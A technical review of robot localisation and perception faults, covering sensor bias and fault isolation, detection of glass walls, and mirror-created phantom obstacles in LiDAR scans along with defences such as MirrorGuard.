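Kharwar reports that *FusionCore* identified a gyroscope bias of 0.008 radians per second within 40 seconds. Without the correction, the heading was off by 55° after two minutes. The program also estimates the bias that a worn tyre causes in the turning rate computed from the wheel encoders. It treats this bias as nearly constant, but the turning error from a 1% mismatch between the wheels grows with speed, so the correction suits a robot that drives at a steady speed.

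Estimating a bias requires a second source of information. If a sensor reads 10 m and nothing else measures position, the filter cannot distinguish a robot at 10 m from one at 9 m whose sensor reads 1 m too far. *FusionCore* uses satellite positions to find the wheel bias, then corrects for it when the satellite signal is lost. An indoor robot would need another reference, such as the heading of a corridor wall in the laser scan.

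Kharwar tested the whole *FusionCore* program against the Kalman filter in the older, widely used *robot_localization* package, using 12 recordings of 55 to 92 minutes from the campus robot. *FusionCore* had the smaller position error in ten. In one of the other two, its error was 98.3 m, compared with 10.6 m for *robot_localization*. The programs differ in many ways, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from bias estimation or adaptive noise. The recordings also covered only outdoor driving.

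The last option is to drop the sensor and continue with the others. Gammelli and colleagues suggest keeping a health score for each sensor and monitoring the dropped one in case it recovers. Whether the robot can continue depends on what else it used the sensor for. The hospital robot, for example, also needs its LiDAR to detect obstacles.

### Working out which sensor is wrong

Chidambaram and colleagues isolate a fault by computing a separate score for each sensor, using only that sensor's readings and noise. A high score identifies the faulty sensor if the prediction is accurate. But the prediction comes from the same set of sensors, so a fault that has already affected the estimate can give a healthy sensor a high score.

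Comparing the sensors directly avoids this problem, but two are not enough to identify the faulty one. In the earlier example of the worn tyre, the encoders indicate a 23° left turn after 20 m of straight driving, while the gyroscope indicates almost none. The difference proves that at least one is wrong, but it would be the same if the robot had turned 23° and the gyroscope had missed it, so the software cannot tell from the difference alone which sensor to drop.

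A third measurement can show whether the gyroscope or the encoders are at fault. If successive laser scans match the gyroscope in showing that the robot has barely turned, the encoders are the outlier. The software can then ignore the encoders, or use the middle of the three values, which a single faulty sensor cannot shift far. If two sensors fail in different ways, all three values may differ, and if they fail in the same way, the software will use their wrong value instead of the correct one.

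Two sensors on the same robot are more likely to be wrong in the same way than it seems. Gammelli and colleagues list shared mountings, timing, vibration and processing as reasons why errors in different sensors can be related. For example, if the LiDAR and the depth camera sit on one bracket and a knock turns it by 2°, both report the wall ahead at the same wrong angle and outvote a third sensor that is mounted elsewhere and reports it correctly. A glass door can have a similar effect on both sensors because both rely on light. Voting therefore works best among sensors that measure the same thing by different physical means and share as few parts as possible.

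Shared information also makes the innovation test less reliable. If two position estimates depend on the same map, an error in the map affects both, and a filter that treats them as independent becomes too confident. S is then too small, and healthy readings start to fail the test. Gammelli and colleagues describe covariance intersection, a cautious way to merge such estimates without assuming independence. If both estimates have an uncertainty of 10 cm, so does the merged one, whereas averaging them as if they were independent would give 7 cm.

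### Tests on groups of robots

Robots that work together can measure each other's positions, which gives each robot another source to check its own sensors against but also lets faults spread between robots. Two research groups evaluated the innovation test in this setting in 2025.

In *Fault-Tolerant Multi-Modal Localization of Multi-Robots on Matrix Lie Groups*, Zarei and Chhabra (2025) used up to three small wheeled robots with IMUs, wheel encoders and cameras. The lead robot found its position from a printed marker on the ceiling, and each follower observed a marker on the robot in front. Reflections from ceiling lights and bumps from foam mats on the floor made some marker readings very noisy. The filter discarded any reading with a score above 40, and the resulting paths stayed close to those recorded by a motion-tracking system. Uncertainty still grew from the leader to the last follower.

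A threshold of 40 is lenient. Each reading combined six numbers for position and orientation with three for velocity, and the 99.9% threshold for nine quantities is only about 28. This leniency may have helped in the trials with sharp turns, where the wheel and IMU estimates failed and the filter recovered by accepting marker readings that must have differed a good deal from its predictions. Zarei and Chhabra present their results as plotted paths and do not report how many faulty readings the test caught or how many good ones it rejected.

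Tasooji and Parasuraman (2025), in *Distributed Fault-Tolerant Multi-Robot Cooperative Localization in Adversarial Environments*, simulated attacks on 17 robots on the Robotarium, a remotely accessible testbed. Inside certain zones, an attacker altered the robots' measurements of each other or jammed their communication. The robots discarded any measurement whose innovation (the difference between the measured and predicted values) exceeded a threshold. Raising the threshold steadily increased the position error because more altered measurements got through. The researchers warn that too low a threshold would reject good measurements, but they give no figures for this.

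Their test also uses the raw size of the innovation, without dividing by S. The measurements combine distance and angle, and the assumed noise in the experiment was ten times as large for the angle. An innovation of a size that is normal for the angle may therefore indicate a serious fault in the distance, yet the test counts both equally towards the threshold.

### Looking for jitter in the velocity estimate

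The filter's own uncertainty figure is a poor guide to whether the filter is working properly, as the 8 cm in the drift example suggests. *When Your State Estimator Has Lost The Plot* (Lanegger, Oleynikova and colleagues, 2026) points out that engineers often tune the assumed noise until the robot performs well, so the noise values no longer describe the real sensors. Bias estimation can make matters worse, because the software may respond to an unexpected event by adjusting the estimated IMU biases until all the readings seem consistent, even though the position is wrong.

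Lanegger and colleagues use only the velocity that the software reports, not these internal figures. Their method calculates how much the last second of velocity estimates varies at each frequency. A drone's real motion appears mostly below 3 Hz. When the IMU's readings conflict with another sensor's, the estimate tends to jump back and forth between them, which adds variation at higher frequencies. The method raises an alarm when the total variation above a chosen cut-off frequency exceeds a threshold.

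The researchers recorded 23 minutes of outdoor flight with a drone that ran three positioning programs, each combining an IMU with a different main sensor. They identified failures by a vote. In each tenth of a second, if two programs agreed on the velocity to within 0.2 m/s and the third differed from both by more, they labelled the third as faulty. When several programs drifted at once, the vote did not work, so they labelled the data by hand. The labelling produced about 17 minutes of healthy estimates and 1.5 minutes of faulty ones.

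In the table, precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and recall is the share of faulty data that raised an alarm.

| Program | Cut-off frequency | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLIO (LiDAR and IMU) | 25 Hz | 84% | 58% |
| RoVIO (camera and IMU) | 10 Hz | 71% | 60% |
| RIO (radar and IMU) | 25 Hz | 61% | 51% |
| All three with one setting | 4 Hz | 78% | 50% |

The method thus missed 40% or more of the faulty data. It has trouble with sensors that stop reporting, which a timer can catch, and with smooth drift, which adds little high-frequency variation. Slow drift is also hard for the innovation test to detect. In a separate flight with accurate reference positions, the method classified RoVIO's condition correctly 85% of the time. It also raised false alarms around take-off, probably because the program had not yet estimated the IMU biases.

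The method needs no examples of failure. When the researchers set the threshold so that only 1.5% of healthy data exceeded it, precision for the LiDAR program was 86% and recall was 57%. A hospital robot could use the same method if its software combines an IMU with another sensor and reports velocity often enough, which means at least 50 times a second for a 25 Hz cut-off. The study did not test the method on wheeled robots, and floor joints and door sills might add high-frequency variation of their own.

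### False alarms and missed faults

A higher threshold rejects fewer healthy readings but lets larger errors pass. If the corridor sensor reports ten times a second, a 95% threshold rejects about 1,800 healthy readings an hour. Raising the threshold to 10.83, the 99.9% level, cuts this to 36 but increases the largest sudden error that can pass from 39 cm to 66 cm.

How much evidence an alarm should require depends on what it triggers. Discarding one of the ten readings that arrive each second does little harm, so a strict threshold is reasonable. Dropping the LiDAR or stopping the robot in a corridor is much more disruptive and should require more evidence. *Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) describes a detector that labels a robot "suspect" only after several alarms in a row, and "fault" only after a longer run.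 The detector also suspends new fault declarations while the filter's uncertainty is high.

Requiring several consecutive alarms greatly reduces false alarms from random noise. At the 95% level and ten readings a second, a healthy sensor causes a false alarm about every two seconds. If the errors are independent, three in a row occur only about once in 14 minutes, and waiting for the third delays the response to a real fault by 0.2 seconds. Requiring consecutive alarms does not help detect a fault that rarely triggers the test.

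False alarms are harder to tolerate when faults are rare. Suppose the jitter method performed as well on the hospital robot as on the LiDAR program, with 57% recall and false alarms for 1.5% of healthy data. In an eight-hour shift with one minute of real failure, it would signal a fault correctly for about 34 seconds and falsely for about seven minutes. The hospital could tolerate this if an alarm only made the robot slow down and check its position against the walls. If every alarm stopped the robot until someone came to look, the staff would probably switch the detector off.

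## Glass walls that laser maps leave out

A LiDAR facing a glass wall can pass all of these tests because the sensor has not failed. It correctly measures the distance to whatever is behind the glass, but it misses the pane because glass reflects so little light back to it.

### What the sensors receive from a pane

When light meets a smooth surface head-on, the share that reflects is

R = ((n − 1)/(n + 1))²

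where n is the refractive index of the material. Window glass has an index of about 1.5, so each face reflects 4% of the light and the two faces of a pane reflect about 8% between them. Weerakoon, Sathyamoorthy and colleagues (2024), in *TOPGN*, put the share that passes through at more than 90%.

The direction of the reflected light matters as much as the amount. A painted wall scatters light in all directions, so some of it reaches the LiDAR from almost any angle. Clean glass reflects like a mirror, so the light returns to the sensor only if the pulse hits the pane at nearly a right angle. If a usable echo requires an angle within 5° of perpendicular, a LiDAR 2 m away detects only a strip of the glass wall about 35 cm wide. In one of Weerakoon and colleagues' test scenes, however, dust on the glass reflected enough light for the LiDAR to detect the pane as an ordinary obstacle.

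Most other pulses pass through the pane, hit something behind it and return. Some reflect off the glass onto objects on the robot's own side and create phantom objects, as mirrors do.

Depth cameras also fail on glass. *Real-Time Glass Detection and Reprojection using Sensor Fusion Onboard Aerial Robots* (Hopkins, Murali and colleagues, 2025) explains that in a time-of-flight camera, which times its own infrared light, the pane appears as a small bright speckle where the light hits it at a right angle, surrounded by empty pixels. According to *Enhancing Glass Surface Reconstruction via Depth Prior for Robot Navigation* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), depth cameras may also report the distance to the background. This error is more dangerous than an empty pixel, which adds nothing to the map, because a background distance is evidence that the space in front of the background is free.

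### From a missing pane to a collision

Tibebu, Roche and colleagues (2021) point out in *LiDAR-Based Glass Detection for Improved Occupancy Grid Mapping* that occupancy grids rely on the assumption that a sensor can detect an obstacle from any angle. Suppose the hospital robot drives past a glass partition and a head-on pulse marks one cell of it as occupied. A moment later, a slanting pulse passes through the same cell and hits a cabinet 3 m behind the glass. Like any reading that is too long, this one can erase a real obstacle from the map, in this case the only part of the partition that the LiDAR had detected. If the red cart is on the far side, the shortest route on the map then leads through the glass.

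Weerakoon and colleagues tested a standard planner that used 2D laser scans on a TurtleBot 2, a small wheeled robot. They set up five scenes with glass, acrylic or clear PVC and ran ten trials in each. The robot reached its goal twice in one scene and never in the other four. Zheng and colleagues found the same problem with depth data they recorded on a phone in a campus lobby. Their planner routed a path through the glass doors on the map built from the raw data, but they did not send a robot along it.

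Ultrasonic sensors and bumpers can detect a glass wall because it reflects sound and blocks the robot, even though it lets light through. *Sensor Data Fusion for a Mobile Robot Using Neural Networks* describes a robot that detected glass better by combining ultrasonic sensors, a LiDAR and a stereo camera than by using the LiDAR alone. But a simple ultrasonic sensor usually has a range of a few metres and gives a single distance for a wide cone. It can detect a pane 2 m ahead without showing where the pane ends and an open doorway begins.

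### Missed glass and blocked floor

Any remedy has to avoid two errors. Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *GlassGuard*, define them for a map made of small cubes called voxels:

- No miss: the map marks every voxel that contains glass as occupied.
- No spill: the map marks every voxel that contains no physical surface as free.

A missed pane can cause a collision, and spill can block a usable route. It is easy to avoid one of these errors if the other is ignored. For example, a map that marks everything as occupied never misses a pane, but it leaves the robot no route to follow.

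Spill is also a problem for systems that detect glass in camera images. In one of Weerakoon and colleagues' scenes, a neural network called TransLab mistook an open glass door for a closed one, and the robot froze before entering the room. Even correctly detected glass can cause spill if the software places it at the wrong angle. If the software places one end of a 4 m pane correctly but gets the angle wrong by 15°, the other end can stick out about 1 m into the corridor.

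### How GlassGuard places a pane

GlassGuard uses a camera to detect glass and a LiDAR to locate it. Guo and colleagues built the system for flat architectural glass and ran it on a wheeled robot.

The software first runs the colour image through a smaller version of SAM3, a general model for outlining objects, to produce a separate mask for each piece of glass. The smaller version uses about a third less memory but is less accurate on one of two standard image sets, where the share of glass it found fell from about 90% to 83%. On the other set, the share stayed at about 92%. Any glass the model misses stays out of the map, because every later step starts from a mask.

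Next, the software selects the LiDAR points that project inside each image mask. It looks for parts of the frame among these points, because many of them lie on objects behind the glass and fitting a plane directly to them would be unreliable. Points stacked over several height levels suggest a vertical post, and a dense line of points suggests a horizontal rail. Two posts or one rail give the direction of a candidate plane.

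Some candidates are wrong because a post may belong to something in front of or behind the pane. GlassGuard therefore checks each candidate's direction using the image alone. A straight edge in the image and the centre of the camera together define a plane in space, and the real edge must lie somewhere in that plane. If the edge is horizontal, it must also be perpendicular to gravity. Only one direction meets both conditions:

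d = (n × g)/|n × g|

where n is a vector perpendicular to the plane through the camera, g is the direction of gravity and × is the vector cross product. The calculation needs no distance measurement, so a misleading LiDAR point cannot affect it.

The software accepts a candidate if its direction differs from d by no more than

0.75·arcsin(2τ/L)

where L is the length of the pane and τ is a tolerance of 0.5 m. The limit never goes below 5° or above 30°. For a 2 m pane it is 22.5°, and for a 4 m pane about 11°, because the same angular error moves the end of a longer pane further. The formula assumes that the plane pivots at its centre. If a 4 m pane pivots at one end, an 11° error moves the other end by about 0.75 m, which is more than the tolerance.

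This check cannot detect a plane that has the right direction but the wrong distance, so GlassGuard uses later views to find those errors. Suppose a pane is 4 m ahead and the software places it at 6 m. From the first viewpoint, the plane lines up with the glass in the image. After the robot moves 1 m sideways, the centre of the real pane is 14° to the side, but the centre of the false one is only 9.5° to the side, so the plane no longer fits the mask. GlassGuard deletes a plane when the mismatch is large or keeps growing.

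The software also deletes planes that cross floor the LiDAR has repeatedly detected, and when planes overlap, it merges them, favouring the one with more LiDAR points behind it. The planner receives the remaining planes as if they were ordinary wall points in the laser scan. When the software removes a plane, the obstacle disappears from the next planning cycle.

### Results over 2.1 km

Guo and colleagues recorded more than an hour of driving over 2.1 km, in nine scenes across six indoor and outdoor environments, by day and at night. The glass included doors, office partitions, frosted panels, balustrades and tinted windows. The team ran each method on the recordings and compared the results with glass positions marked by hand.

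One baseline was MonoGlass3D, a neural network that predicts glass planes from a colour image. The other was the method of Zheng and colleagues, which uses a neural network's estimate of the scene's shape to correct measured depth. In the table, "found at all" is the share of visible glass voxels (1 m across) that a method detected at least once. "Found from 5 m" counts only detections made while the robot was at least 5 m away.

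| Method | Found at all | Found from 5 m | False voxels per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonoGlass3D | 61.0% | 34.6% | 290.2 |
| Zheng and colleagues | 44.4% | 28.0% | 85.4 |
| GlassGuard, same camera view | 82.1% | 68.8% | 16.7 |
| GlassGuard, panoramic camera | 85.2% | 71.4% | 15.3 |

With the same camera view, GlassGuard found 82% of the glass, while the baselines found at most 61% and produced 5 to 17 times as many false voxels. The baselines had more false voxels partly because they cannot delete wrong detections. When Guo and colleagues switched off GlassGuard's own merging and deletion in four of the scenes, it still found 88% of the glass, compared with 52% and 48% for the baselines. But its false voxels rose to 88 per frame, slightly more than the 79 from Zheng and colleagues' method.

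The check against later views also deletes some real glass. In the same four scenes, it lowered the share of glass within 2 m of the robot that appeared on the map from 97% to 92%, and it reduced the total number of false voxels over the run by only 10%. Guo and colleagues keep the check because no other part of the system removes a plane that hangs above the floor at the wrong distance.

The hospital robot would need finer maps, because a false voxel 1 m across could block a doorway on the map. Over all nine scenes, the GlassGuard version with the ordinary camera view had 84% of the glass within 2 m on its map at any moment with 1 m voxels, but only 70% with 0.5 m voxels. This measure also counts a pane as covered if the map marks a neighbouring voxel. GlassGuard takes about 0.74 seconds per image on a laptop graphics processor, and a robot moving at 1 m/s travels 74 cm in that time.

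GlassGuard also assumes that glass is flat and nearly vertical, so it does not handle curved walls or strongly tilted panes. Frameless glass will probably be difficult too, because the candidates come from posts and rails. Tibebu and colleagues raise the same objection to earlier frame-based methods. The GlassGuard paper shows examples of planned routes that avoid the glass but does not measure how often a robot reaches its goal.

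### Other ways to find glass

The alternative with the simplest hardware uses the strength of the LiDAR's echoes. Weerakoon and colleagues divide the echoes into three height bands. A pane produces a strong echo at the height of the sensor, where pulses hit it head-on, and almost none above or below. Their software draws a short line through that spot, at right angles to the beam, and the planner treats everything beyond it as blocked. In the five scenes where the planner had succeeded in at most two of ten trials without this method, it succeeded in six to ten with it. This is the best evidence from actual driving for any of these methods, though ten trials per scene is few.

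The method needs a LiDAR that scans at several heights, and it failed on some tilted or sharply angled panes. The line also sometimes covered an open passage beside the glass, and the robot froze. *Robotic Contextual Awareness for Human-Robot Collaboration and Environmental Understanding* (2026) notes that echo strength depends on the surface's reflectance and roughness as well as distance and angle, so a filter that removes weak echoes can also remove real points on the floor. Tibebu and colleagues add that vibration or uneven ground can shift the beam away from the narrow angle at which glass reflects strongly.

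One method detects glass by measuring how much neighbouring distance readings vary. Laser pulses that pass through glass hit objects at different distances, so a group of 11 neighbouring readings tends to vary more than it would on a solid wall. The method detected glass, including frameless glass, with 96.2% accuracy in three indoor experiments. It would probably do worse with a bare wall behind the pane.

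A robot with only a depth camera can use what a neural network has learned about the shapes of rooms. In Zheng and colleagues' method, the network predicts the relative depth of each pixel, and the software finds the scale and offset that best match these predictions to the camera's real measurements. The software calculates a scale and offset from each of several small patches of the image and keeps the pair with the lowest total error, so readings from the glass have little influence as long as they are a minority. On 316 images with badly corrupted depth, the average error over the whole image was 17%, compared with 32% when the software fitted all pixels at once. An error of 17% is about half a metre at a distance of 3 m. The method fails when a large pane fills most of the image and the camera measures the background through it.

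Radar works for a different reason: glass reflects a larger share of it than of visible light. *GlassFormer* (Grover, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) gives the relative permittivity of glass at 60 GHz as about 6 to 8. The refractive index is roughly the square root of that, so by the formula above the front face reflects about 18% to 23% of the radar's power, compared with 4% of visible light. The system marks pixels as possible glass when the depth camera returns no reading, or a much greater distance than the radar does. A neural network then combines these pixels with the colour image.

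In good light, the average overlap between the predicted and correct areas was about 88% with or without the radar. In low light, the radar raised the overlap from 49% to 59%. The radar has a single beam about 40° wide and cannot locate the edges of a pane by itself. Grover and colleagues measured only how well the system outlined glass in images, so its effect on collisions is unknown.

Hopkins and colleagues put an ultrasonic sensor on a 280-gram drone with a time-of-flight camera. The ultrasonic distance lets the software discard objects behind the pane, which makes the bright speckle on the glass easier to find. The software then assigns the speckle's distance to the empty area around it. When the drone approached head-on and there were objects behind the pane, the system detected the glass in about 80% of cases, compared with 66% without ultrasound. At an angle of 5°, it detected the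 glass in 41% of cases with or without ultrasound. Some panes had stickers that help people notice glass, and these prevented the speckle from forming.

A robot can also check for glass by touching the suspected pane. In *Active Contact Engagement for Aerial Navigation in Unknown Environments with Glass*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fitted a drone with two flexible feelers weighing 3.3 grams each. When the planned route crosses something the camera identifies as glass, the drone approaches it at 0.2 m/s. If the feelers bend, the software adds the pane to the map at the point of contact. If the drone passes through without touching anything, the software records that there is no glass.

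In one trial with a half-open sliding window, the camera identified both halves as glass. The drone touched the closed half, then flew slowly through the open one and reached its goal after 33 seconds. A planner that relied only on the camera would have found no way through. In simulations with ten destinations, the planner that used touch averaged 223 seconds, compared with 282 for one that avoided everything the camera identified as glass. The simulator supplied the camera's detections, including deliberate false ones, so the time saved depends on how often a real camera falsely detects glass.

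Touch could suit a slow hospital robot with a soft bumper, but it only helps with panes that the camera has already noticed. Each false detection also wastes about ten seconds, because the drone flies at touching speed from 1 m in front of the suspected pane to 1 m beyond it.

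## Mirrors that create or hide obstacles in laser scans

Like clean glass, a mirror sends a LiDAR pulse straight back to the sensor only when the pulse hits it nearly head-on. At other angles, the mirror reflects the pulse onto another object, whereas glass would let it through. The LiDAR then reports that object in the wrong place and misses whatever is behind the mirror.

### Where the phantom appears

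Suppose the hospital robot is 3 m from a mirror. One of its laser pulses bounces off the mirror, hits a bed 2 m further on, and returns by the same route. The light has travelled 10 m in about 33 nanoseconds. The sensor assumes a straight path and halves the total, so it places a point 5 m away in the direction it fired:

reported range = distance from sensor to mirror + distance from mirror to object

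The mirror is 3 m away in that direction, so the point is 2 m behind it. Other pulses reach other parts of the bed in the same way, and together they produce a phantom bed at the place where a person would see the reflection. For a flat mirror that passes through a point m, an object at position q produces a phantom at

p = q − 2((q − m)·n)n

where n is a vector of length 1 perpendicular to the mirror. The robot's position does not appear in this formula. If the bed and the mirror stay still, the phantom stays still too, just as a real bed would while the robot drives past.

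The robot can detect a phantom obstacle only through the outline of the mirror, so the phantom always lies behind the mirror as seen from the robot. A mirror on a corridor wall therefore creates phantoms beyond the wall, where the robot has no reason to drive. A mirror at a corner is more of a problem because the robot's route may lead through the space behind it.

The robot's own reflection moves when the robot does. If the robot drives straight at a mirror at 1 m/s, its reflection approaches it at 2 m/s. The reflection is always twice as far from the robot as the mirror is, so a robot that stops 50 cm short of its reflection is only 25 cm from the mirror.

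### How a real object disappears

A laser reading that shows a phantom bed behind a mirror can also erase the mirror from the costmap, just as a reading taken through glass can erase the pane.

Anything behind the mirror is also missing from the scan, because no pulse reaches it. The LiDAR may detect neither the mirror nor the object behind it. If a wooden board hid the object instead, the LiDAR would detect the board and the robot would avoid both.

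What the LiDAR measures depends on where the mirror reflects its light. If the light goes into the sky, nothing comes back and the scan has a gap. If it hits the floor, the scan shows more floor behind the mirror, because an upright mirror does not change the height of what it reflects. This is more misleading than a gap because the software treats the floor as an unbroken surface to drive on.

A gap in a scan can also mislead software. *Invisible but Detected* (2025) describes an attack on networks that detect cars in LiDAR scans. A real car blocks the laser and leaves an empty "shadow" behind it. In the attack, mirror sheets removed nearly all the points from an area, and the networks detected a car that was not there. In physical tests, the success rate reached 100% against one network at 10 m and 98% against another. The hospital robot's costmap does not use shadows, so this attack would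 not affect it in the same way.

### Mirrors in indoor maps

In *Experimental Analysis of the Behavior of Mirror-like Objects in LiDAR-Based Robot Navigation*, Damodaran, Mozaffari and colleagues (2023) drove a TurtleBot with a 2D LiDAR through a walled area of about 3.7 m by 1.8 m. They tested four arrangements of one to three mirrors, three times each. The robot's maps showed walls behind the mirrors, at the same distance as the real walls in front, and left out parts of the mirrors. The robot also detected itself when it faced a mirror squarely. With two parallel mirrors, false walls appeared on both sides.

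Changing the mapping program does not solve the problem. *Detection of Reflections in Range Measurements for Faultless SLAM* compares maps that three SLAM programs built from the same recording of a place with one mirror. All three maps contain false structures.

These false structures do little harm to position estimation. Yang and Wang (2008), in *Dealing with Laser Scanner Failure*, point out that a robot can still build a map and find its position well if it treats reflections as part of the building. The reflections of fixed objects in a fixed mirror are as steady as real walls, so the robot can use them as landmarks. But the map may show open floor where the mirror stands, which makes it dangerous for planning routes. In a forum thread, *Wyze Vacuum Mirror Issue/Question*, the owner of a robot vacuum reports that it maps large mirrors leaning against a wall as floor, then bumps into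 them. This is only one person's account, but it is consistent with how mirrors reflect laser beams.

### Tests on a self-driving car

In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) used mirrors to create phantom objects and hide real ones. They tested a Kia Soul with a roof-mounted LiDAR on a closed site in clear, dry weather. The car ran Autoware, an open-source self-driving stack, and used a neural network called CenterPoint to detect objects.

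In the removal test, the researchers parked the car with a traffic cone 4 m in front of it and placed a mirror in between. They made two ten-second recordings at each of four mirror angles. The cone was missing from the scans at every angle, and the car's occupancy grid showed free space where the cone and the mirror stood. The car did not drive itself towards the hidden cone, so the test shows that a mirror can erase an obstacle from the map but not that this would cause a collision.

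In the phantom tests, the car turned past a set of roadside mirrors at about 8 km/h. The mirrors reflected the car, so the phantom was a displaced copy of it. With the smallest mirror area, 0.18 m², Autoware reported an unknown object. With 0.36 m², it reported a car at 65% confidence, and with 0.60 m², the confidence rose to 74%.

Yahia and colleagues then tested the largest mirror area with Autoware driving the car. The car braked to a stop for the phantom at all three mirror angles. At one angle, the phantom appeared only a few metres away and the car stopped very abruptly. At another, it appeared early and the car stopped before the turn. The paper describes the successful attacks but does not give the number of failed attempts.

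A later analysis of the phantom recordings suggests that the "car" label was intermittent. In *MirrorGuard*, Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues (2026) ran CenterPoint on 216 scans that contained a phantom, and it reported a car in only 13. But Autoware's planner stops for any obstacle in the vehicle's path, whatever its label. In the three recordings with the largest mirror area, the phantom overlapped that path, including a 30 cm safety margin, in 41 of 85 scans. This overlap explains the braking more easily than the confidence scores do.

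The crashes happened only in simulation. In CARLA, a driving simulator, Yahia and colleagues added false points to the scans of a car approaching a junction. The car braked from over 25 km/h to a stop in about a second, and the car behind ran into it. This happened with all three mirror arrangements they report, including one that produced only about 25 false points. CARLA's own driving program controlled the car, so the tests do not show how readily Autoware would brake.

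### A mirror that moves

Phantom objects created by a fixed mirror stay in place and can serve as landmarks, but they shift when the mirror moves. If a mirror turns by 1°, the reflected beam turns by 2°, and a phantom 10 m behind the mirror shifts sideways by about 35 cm. Scan matching, which estimates the robot's motion by aligning successive scans, may mistake that shift for the robot's own motion.

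*MirrorDrift* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three SLAM programs, first in simulation and then with an electric wheelchair on an outdoor course, where a person moved a full-length mirror by hand beside the route. The table gives the position errors.

| Program | Simulation, no mirror | Simulation, moving mirror | Wheelchair, moving mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| KISS-ICP (LiDAR only) | 0.06 m | 3.31 m | 6.03 m |
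| FAST-LIO2 (LiDAR and IMU) | 0.20 m | 2.29 m | 3.46 m |
| GLIM (LiDAR and IMU) | 0.21 m | 2.90 m | 4.77 m |

Phantom points caused most of the error. In simulations where the mirror hid real objects but created no phantoms, the error stayed below 25 cm for all three programs. The mirror's effect also weakened as it moved away from the route, and most of the effect required a mirror within about 3 m. This limits the effect on a wide road, but almost any mirror in a hospital corridor would be close enough.

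The wheelchair is closer in size and speed to a delivery robot than a car is. But the experiment measured only errors in the estimated path, not how a robot would act on them. The errors would probably be smaller on the hospital robot, because it also compares its scans with a stored floor map and uses wheel encoders, which a mirror cannot affect. Nagata and colleagues suggest wheel measurements as one defence.

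### Why defences against injected pulses miss mirrors

Many LiDAR attacks use a separate laser to send false echoes. Newer LiDARs make this difficult by varying the timing of their pulses or giving them a recognisable pattern, or fingerprint, and rejecting light that does not match. A mirror gets past these defences because it returns the sensor's own pulses, with the correct fingerprint and a genuine travel time. The LiDAR on the wheelchair used pulse fingerprinting and still recorded the phantoms.

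Software that looks for physically impossible objects can also fail to identify phantoms. Bouferroum and colleagues tested three of these methods on 191 phantoms from the car recordings. CARLO, which checks whether an object blocks the laser as a solid object should, missed all of them in its main test. So did ADoPT, which checks whether objects behave consistently over time. Shadow-Catcher, which looks for missing shadows, could not separate phantoms from real vehicles. They rebuilt the methods from published descriptions and simplified some parts, so the original programs might score differently.

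The phantoms in the recordings were unusually dim, which makes brightness a useful clue. A test that treated dark points as suspicious ranked a phantom point above an ordinary one 88% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Yahia and colleagues had suggested the opposite approach of looking for returns that are "too perfect", as expected from a mirror-like surface. A test that treated bright points as suspicious ranked the phantom point higher only 13% of the time.

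Another type of sensor can help. Yahia and colleagues added a thermal camera, which showed no warm object where the LiDAR reported a car. This check would be less useful in a hospital, where a real supply cart is also at room temperature. An ordinary camera mounted near the LiDAR may not distinguish a reflection from a real object either, because it captures the same reflection in the same direction.

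### How MirrorGuard finds phantom points

MirrorGuard removes phantom points from a LiDAR scan before the rest of the navigation stack uses it. It needs no extra sensor or training data. It first looks for possible mirrors, which it identifies as flat, nearly upright surfaces between 2 and 18 m away that are much brighter than their surroundings. It can therefore detect a mirror only if the mirror returns some light directly to the LiDAR. The program then applies three tests to the points that appear behind each possible mirror.

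**The line of sight must cross the mirror.** With the sensor at the origin, the line to a point p meets the plane of the mirror at λp, where

λ = (m·n)/(p·n)

If λ is between 0 and 1, the plane lies between the sensor and the point. For a mirror 3 m straight ahead and a point 5 m away in the same direction, λ is 0.6. The program also checks that the crossing point is inside the mirror's outline.

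**The mirror must be opaque.** Light cannot travel directly from an object behind an opaque mirror to the sensor, so a point that appears there must be a reflection. This is not true of glass, because the LiDAR can measure real objects through it. The program also has to allow for uncertainty at the mirror's edges, where part of a beam may miss the mirror.

The phantom should be dim because the light bounces off the mirror twice, once on the way out and once on the way back. If the mirror reflects a share ρ of the light each time, ρ² remains. A mirror with a reflectance of 0.9 leaves 0.81 of the light.

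The phantoms in the recordings were much dimmer than that, at 14% to 17% of the brightness of other objects at a similar distance. If the mirror alone had caused this, its reflectance would have been about 0.4, which is very low for a silvered mirror. Most of the dimness must therefore have come from the reflected car, perhaps from its paint or the angle of its surfaces. Even a white car produced a phantom with only 13.5% of the background brightness.

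MirrorGuard usually needs at least four scans to confirm a phantom. Until then, it holds back the suspicious points, about 5% of a scan on average, and passes on the rest. After confirmation, it also removes neighbouring points that belong to the phantom. The mirror itself stays in the scan as an obstacle.

### Results on recordings and in simulation

Bouferroum and colleagues tested MirrorGuard on nine recordings of the attack by Yahia and colleagues, which covered three mirror sizes and three angles. They labelled 21,837 phantom points by hand in 224 scans. MirrorGuard removed 96.31% of these points, and 98.30% of the points it removed were reflections. It wrongly removed 483 of 22.9 million other points.

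The next table shows what the tests contribute. Precision is the share of removed points that were reflections.

| Tests used | Phantom points removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Line of sight | 96.8% | 58.4% |
| Line of sight and opacity | 97.2% | 90.6% |
| Full program | 96.3% | 98.3% |

The line-of-sight test alone finds nearly all the phantom points, but about 40% of the points it removes are not reflections. The other tests mainly keep points on real objects from being removed.

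After filtering, the phantom overlapped the car's path in one of the 85 scans mentioned earlier, down from 41. CenterPoint still detected 3,275 of the 3,296 real objects it had detected before filtering. Processing averaged 59 milliseconds per scan on a server processor, and for 98.9% of scans it finished within the 100 milliseconds before the next one. On a single processor thread, the main filter alone averaged 93 milliseconds, so a small robot's computer might be too slow.

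The researchers also trained five machine-learning detectors on the recordings. The best, LMNet, removed 98.4% of phantom points with 97.2% precision when its training data included the mirror angle used in the test. When the test angle was outside the range in its training data, it removed only 50%. MirrorGuard removed 96.6% of phantom points in the same recordings.

The recordings all come from one site and one LiDAR, and three people worked on both MirrorGuard and the original attack. One of MirrorGuard's detection rules uses limits based on that attack, which may have improved the result. The effect was probably small, since MirrorGuard still removed 94.1% of phantom points with that rule and one other switched off.

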